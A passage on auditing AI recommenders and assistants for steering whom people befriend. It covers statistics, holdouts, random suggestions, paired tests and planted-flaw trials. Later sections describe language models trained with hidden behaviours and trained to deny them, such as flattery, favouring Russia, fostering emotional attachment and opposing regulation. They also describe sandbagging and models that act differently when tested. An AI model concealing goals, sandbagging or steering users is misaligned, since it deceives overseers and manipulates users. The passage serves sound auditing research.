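n = 7.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 19,600 suggestions

Detecting the same skew among new friendships would take 19,600 friendships. If 0.1 per cent of displayed pairs become friends, that means displaying 19.6 million pairs. Checking suggestions takes a thousandth as many displayed pairs, so outside auditors could do it. But a skew in suggestions doesn't show how many friendships it changed. These figures assume that the fair share is known to be 50 per cent. If the auditor has to estimate that share from a second sample, each sample needs about 39,200 suggestions.

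These figures assume that the suggestions are independent, but twenty suggestions to Ana all depend on her contacts. If each user supplies m suggestions, and ρ measures how alike one user's suggestions are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then n suggestions are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 suggestions per user and a ρ of 0.05, the auditor needs about 38,200 suggestions from 1,900 users. With a ρ of 0.3, the number rises to about 131,000 from 6,600 users. It is better to recruit more people than to collect more from each, because with a ρ of 0.3 Ana's suggestions are never worth more than three or four independent ones, however many she supplies.

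Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 0.05 threshold and the software treats them all fairly, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The Holm correction reduces this risk. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, tests the first at 0.05/20, the second at 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold. To find the one-point skew at the strictest threshold, the auditor needs about 37,300 independent suggestions instead of 19,600. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* applied this correction to its 13 hypotheses.

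### Members who never receive suggestions

A lasting holdout group is the most direct way to count the social ties an AI system causes. When Twitter began ranking its home feed by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological version. This group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021).

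"Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter" found that ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party in six of seven countries. In Canada, ranking increased the reach of the Conservatives' tweets by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. But among individual politicians in Canada, Britain and the United States, party made no detectable difference. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. An auditor looking for steering therefore has to decide in advance whether to measure a whole group's reach or a typical member's.

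The holdout users still saw posts that others had shared from ranked feeds, and Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured differences too small. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed in response to the experiment.

In a people recommender, a held-out member can still receive friend requests from people who saw that member's name. The company could prevent this by keeping held-out members out of everyone else's suggestions, but that would weaken its other tests. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) calculates how much it would weaken them for features that require both people in a pair to be eligible. If a share f of members is held out and a new experiment covers a share p of members, the experiment creates only (1 − f)(1 − p/2) of the full difference in exposure. With 20 per cent held out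 and an experiment on 2 per cent, that is 79 per cent, so a feature that adds one friend would appear to add 0.79. Dividing by 0.79 corrects the estimate, provided the effect is proportional to exposure. A holdout of 1 per cent causes only a trivial loss.

Another design gives everyone in a cluster of users the same version, as IBM did with its groups. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou used this design to study how people share with each other. Clusters would contain the effects of a people recommender less well. If the software introduces Ana to a teacher across town, the new tie connects two clusters, and such ties may change the network most.

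A holdout also has to run for a long time, because an effect can change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of specialists from 15 platforms, where a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The specialists thought that short and long experiments rarely show effects in opposite directions. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality checks from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

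That experience mostly concerns activity and revenue. The direction of effects on a network's shape may be less stable, since friend-of-friend suggestions in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues lowered inequality at first and raised it later. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

### Everyone the software considered

A holdout could show that suggestions cause few friendships with people who distrust AI, but not at which step the software drops those people. To find out, an auditor needs a log of every candidate at each step.

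*Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) describes LinkedIn's recommender for connections, in which an allow list removes ineligible people, several candidate generators propose names, and a final ranker orders them. To test a new generator, LinkedIn can compute the rankings with and without it, then merge the two into the list that members see. The merging moved each person by two or three places on average. LinkedIn can therefore already compute lists that it doesn't show, although it built this system to test features, not to look for steering.

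Suppose people who distrust AI make up 20 per cent of those on the allow list, 20 per cent of the candidates the generators produce and 12 per cent of the people Ana sees. The skew must then come from the ranking. If their share had already fallen to 12 per cent among the candidates, the auditor would examine the generators instead.

Such a log is useful only if it is complete. *When Category Means Move* (2026) notes that a public dataset from Kuaishou includes neither the position of a randomly inserted video nor the video it replaced. Sources can also overlap so that switching off one at a time reveals nothing, as FunnelAudit showed for films and shopping. In the same work, Li and colleagues compared recommenders whose results differed in no more than 2.4 per cent of cases, yet the sets of sources responsible for leaving an item out differed by 21 to 54 per cent. An explanation of why one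 version omits Dev may therefore be wrong for the next version, even if Ana's list looks the same.

### Suggestions made at random

If members usually decline people who distrust AI, a recommender that predicts acceptance will learn to stop showing those people. Ordinary records cover only the people the software showed, so they can't establish whether members really prefer others.

Randomly suggesting some people would help reveal steering. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou that occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, and recorded 1,186,059 such replacements among 27,285 users. A social network could similarly fill one in 200 suggestion slots with a random eligible person. If members accepted randomly suggested people at the same rate whether or not those people distrusted AI, but the ranker showed people who distrust AI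 half as often as others, members' preferences would not explain the gap.

The test needs many random suggestions because people rarely accept suggestions. If they accept 0.1 per cent, detecting a 5 per cent difference between two groups takes 12.8 million random suggestions, or nearly 2.6 billion suggestions in all if one in 200 is random. LinkedIn makes billions of suggestions a day and could collect enough data within days, or somewhat longer if members accepted random people less often, but a small dating service could never collect enough. Random suggestions can also do harm by revealing a connection or suggesting a child to an adult, so the company would have to remove some people from the pool first, and the test couldn't detect bias in how the company chose whom to remove.

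Companies usually limit random rankings to a small share of traffic because they give users worse suggestions and reduce revenue. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Yao and colleagues, 2022) instead used LinkedIn's old A/B tests to estimate how much a person's position in People You May Know affects their chance of getting an invitation. People at the top get more invitations partly because they are better suggestions, so simply comparing invitation rates by position would be misleading.

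The researchers therefore looked for tests that had changed the prediction of whether the other person would accept. Such a change moves Dev up or down Ana's list for reasons unrelated to whether she wants to invite him. They found that position affected invitations, so software could steer Ana away from Dev by moving him down her list without removing him.

### Requests that differ in one trait

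To test whether the software responds to Dev's views, an auditor could create two profiles that are identical except that one has joined a group critical of AI, and compare how often each appears in suggestions. To test an assistant, the auditor could describe the same quarrel to it twice, with the friend criticising AI in one version and Ana's car in the other. The car version is a control, because an assistant that discourages contact with every critical friend is not singling out critics of AI.

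Pairing also reduces the number of requests an auditor needs. Suppose the two requests in a pair get different results 10 per cent of the time, and one trait is favoured by one percentage point overall. The variance of the difference is then about 0.10, so the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 7,800 pairs. With two unrelated samples and results near 50 per cent, the auditor would need about 39,200 requests in each sample.

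*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* shows how to plan such an audit. The researchers fixed 3,024 sets of invented doctors before the main test, so anyone can test a new model on the same choices. They counted differences within 1.5 percentage points in either direction as equal treatment. Pooling the models let them detect differences of less than one percentage point, but they judged that they would have too little data on any single model.

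The choice of cue can change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers, and the apparent bias varied in both direction and size. Joining a group critical of AI might also suggest that Dev is older or that he cares about politics. An auditor should try several cues and look for a result that appears with all of them.

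Auditors can use AI agents as test accounts that browse and respond like users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases each agent's character on survey data and compares each character only with itself, so that the agent's own biases cancel out. This works only if the biases are the same in both conditions. An agent that is friendlier towards people who like AI would distort this particular test.

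Averages can hide steering aimed at a few people, like the manipulation in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Suppose an assistant discourages contact with a friend in 20 per cent of its conversations with most users, but in 50 per cent of those with the most easily influenced 2 per cent. The overall average rises only to 20.6 per cent, and detecting that difference takes about 70,500 conversations in each of two groups. If the test covered only the susceptible users, 36 conversations in each group would be enough, but the auditor would first have to identify those users.

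### What the stated objective would have chosen

A recommender with a legitimate objective can still produce skewed results. LinkedIn keeps the exact objective of People You May Know secret, according to *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022).

One proposed test is based on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If the software gives people in two groups the same score, they should connect at the same rate on average. Suppose it predicts a 10 per cent chance of a connection for certain nurses and certain teachers. If 10 per cent of those nurses connect but 14 per cent of the teachers do, the software has underrated the teachers. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 1,030 suggestions from each group.

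This method separates the software's bias from the members' own. If members prefer nurses and the software predicts that correctly, the software passes. Yu and Saint-Jacques used the method to check two LinkedIn algorithms for gender bias. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) describes a related check on People Also Viewed, which suggests more profiles to a member viewing one. The check compared how members responded to women suggested by two versions of the software.

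The test can't detect a skew that is part of the real objective. If the operator secretly rewarded friendships between people who like its assistant, and the software predicted those friendships well, equal scores would still lead to equal results. The auditor has to compare the ranking with the objective the company publicly states.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that could be used to test for steering. The researchers trained one simple, readable model to imitate a secret system's scores and another to predict actual outcomes, then looked at where the two differed. For friend suggestions, the first model would imitate the ranking, and the second would predict who connects and keeps in touch. If distrust of AI lowered a user's rank in the first model but not their chance of a connection in the second, the system's stated objective would not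 explain the lower rank.

A system that doesn't steer could still fail this test because the simple models lack some of its inputs. For example, people who distrust AI might log in less often, and the ranking might reflect that. Tan and colleagues also designed a check for missing inputs. They applied it to public data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that the data probably lacked at least one important input.

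Ordinary users might detect some hidden instructions without access to scores. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) proved that a small group of users can detect undisclosed advertising by pooling reports of whether each recommendation satisfied them. This method would probably miss steering that left users satisfied.

### The network over several years

A slight skew in suggestions might take years to matter, so auditors also need to track the resulting ties. One useful measure is the share of ties that fall within groups, divided by the share that group sizes alone would produce. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) applies this measure to networks generated by language models. For the six nurses and teachers in the earlier example, the ratio is 6/7 divided by 7/15, or 1.84, and it rises to 1.88 when Ana befriends Dev. An auditor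 could calculate the same ratio every month, grouping people by whether they trust or distrust AI.

If suggestions cause a fifth of new ties, a skew of one percentage point in the successful suggestions changes the mix of all new ties by only 0.2 points. Detecting that takes about 490,000 new ties, even if the auditor knows exactly what mix to expect. Twitter was already gaining millions of follows a day in 2010, so a large platform has enough data. Knowing what mix to expect is harder, because an election or a news story about AI could easily shift who befriends whom by that much. Tracking the mix of new ties is therefore better for finding changes that need investigation than for proving what caused them.

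### From a skew to its source

A skew against people who distrust AI would look the same whether it came from members' choices, the training objective, the operator or an aim of the system. To tell these possible causes apart, an auditor has to change one at a time, and the sequence below is a proposed way to do so.

Suppose an assistant drafts discouraging replies to 30 per cent of messages from friends who criticise AI and to 20 per cent of messages from other friends. The auditor wrote all the messages, so the user's choices can't explain the ten-point gap. About 290 replies to each group of friends are enough to detect a gap of that size. The auditor then removes the operator's standing instructions and repeats the test. If the gap remains, those instructions did not cause it. Next, the auditor tests a version that engineers trained without users' ratings. If the gap shrinks to two points,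 training on ratings accounts for most of it. Confirming that eight-point drop takes about 860 replies to each group from each version.

An auditor of a friend recommender could rerun old requests with the company's business rules switched off, then rerun them with a different objective.

Neither step is conclusive. An operator can influence a model through its training data as well as its instructions, so the auditor also needs training records. The remaining two points might come from an aim to steer users, or from advice columns in the training data that recommend avoiding people who criticize you.

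To show that the system has an aim, an auditor would need evidence that it pursues the same result by different means. The auditor could forbid the assistant to comment on friends. If the assistant then began to fill the user's evenings when Dev was free, and did this only with friends who criticise AI, a habit of making such comments would no longer explain its behaviour well. The auditor would still have to repeat the earlier steps for the new behaviour, because training or a hidden instruction could have taught that too.

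A system may also behave differently when someone tests it.

### Systems with a planted bias

Before trusting these methods, auditors could try them on systems whose flaws someone else already knows. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes, using records from a trial of 19,435 people, then made 24 copies and gave each a flaw, such as treating a known risk factor as protective.

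OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could obtain the models' predictions but could not see inside them, and it was not told that some had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, or 96 per cent. The three audits of each model always agreed, so by the formula for repeated suggestions, the 72 audits count as only 24 independent audits. The 95 per cent interval is therefore 80 to 99 per cent, instead of the 88 to 99 per cent calculated by treating all 72 as independent.

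The clean models and a check on every report showed that GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a standard that Liu and Yang had set beforehand. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An auditor can find nearly every planted flaw by reporting enough suspicions. A simple program written to look for the three known types of flaw found all 24, so success at finding expected flaws is weak evidence of an ability to find unexpected ones.

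A similar trial for people recommenders could be run now in simulation. One team could build 24 recommenders that all disadvantage the same group. The skew would come only from simulated members' preferences in six of them, from a side effect of the objective in six, from an operator's rule in six, and from an aim the team had trained into the system in six. A second team would have to name the source for each without being told the answers. Someone guessing at random would get six right on average, and 11 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. The first six recommenders would show how often auditors blame the system for a skew that came only from members' preferences.

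### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers have run exercises of this kind on language models, but not to test how the models influence which people meet. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that asking models questions was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

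Both summaries come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which describes a much larger exercise. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit to it. Some flattered users, some favoured Russia's interests, and some secretly tried to make users emotionally attached to them, the behaviour closest to steering relationships. An investigating AI questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

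With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest set of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest set, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

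The investigator reliably found the models that sought emotional attachment, because the behaviour showed in their ordinary replies. It had more trouble when a behaviour depended on the user. One type of model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The same tool might expose an assistant that discouraged only friendships with critics of AI.

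These percentages are a rough guide at best. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none, and ten guesses is generous. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours taught by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more gradually.

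### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity down into features that people can often label, such as "government regulation". In AuditBench, some models quietly opposed AI regulation. For one of these, ordinary questioning found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. The best methods that used only questions and answers found it in 15.

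That was typical. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some easy cases but never outperformed the best questioning tools. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they slightly reduced the investigator's average success. One tool, which altered the models' activity to make them more honest, lowered success from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, partly because models confessed to faults they did not have. Liu and Yang also found little gain from internal access. For two neural networks, an audit with access to the weights explained 95.1 per cent of the variation in predictions, compared with 94.7 per cent for one limited to queries.

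For now, interpretability is most useful for suggesting what to test. In principle, it could do more in the case of Ana and Dev. If researchers found a feature that was active whenever a friend criticised AI, they could suppress it and ask the assistant for the same drafts again. If the drafts to Dev became warmer and the others stayed the same, the feature probably affected how the assistant treated him. This would not prove an aim, because an assistant has to recognise criticism to answer a message sensibly. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the same feature also stopped the assistant from filling Dev's free evenings.

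### Private conversations, shared models and no one left to compare

Private conversations are the most revealing records of an assistant's influence. A company could have software on its own servers label each conversation for whether the friend discussed had criticised AI and whether the assistant discouraged contact, then release only the totals. The labels would contain errors. If 10 per cent of judgements about discouragement were wrong in each direction, the gap between discouragement rates of 30 and 20 per cent would shrink to eight points, and detecting it would take about 510 conversations of each kind instead of 290, which is manageable. A more serious problem would arise if the software made more mistakes about critics of AI than about others, which is possible if the company uses the same model for the assistant and the labelling.

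If several companies build their assistants on the same model, comparing their users could miss a bias that all the assistants share. Auditors would also learn little more about AI in general from a thousand customers' assistants that use this model than from one. They should therefore put the same requests to models from different developers, although these may have similar biases if their training was similar. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers and software developers use the same model very differently, so an overall average may describe neither group. An assistant could be harmless when it drafts business emails but harmful when it discusses a quarrel.

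Eventually, AI may have influenced everyone's friendships. A platform could still create a holdout group by withholding suggestions from some users, but people who stop getting suggestions differ from people who never got them. On X, turning the algorithm on changed whom people followed, while turning it off had no detectable effect. New members would make a better holdout group, although earlier suggestions would still have shaped the networks of the people they meet.

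A company could instead keep some users on an old version. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a "cumulative holdback" experiment at Netflix, which withheld a series of improvements from a control group to measure their combined effect on what people watch. A similar test of a people recommender would show whether newer versions change ties more than the old one did, but it would not reveal a bias that both versions share.
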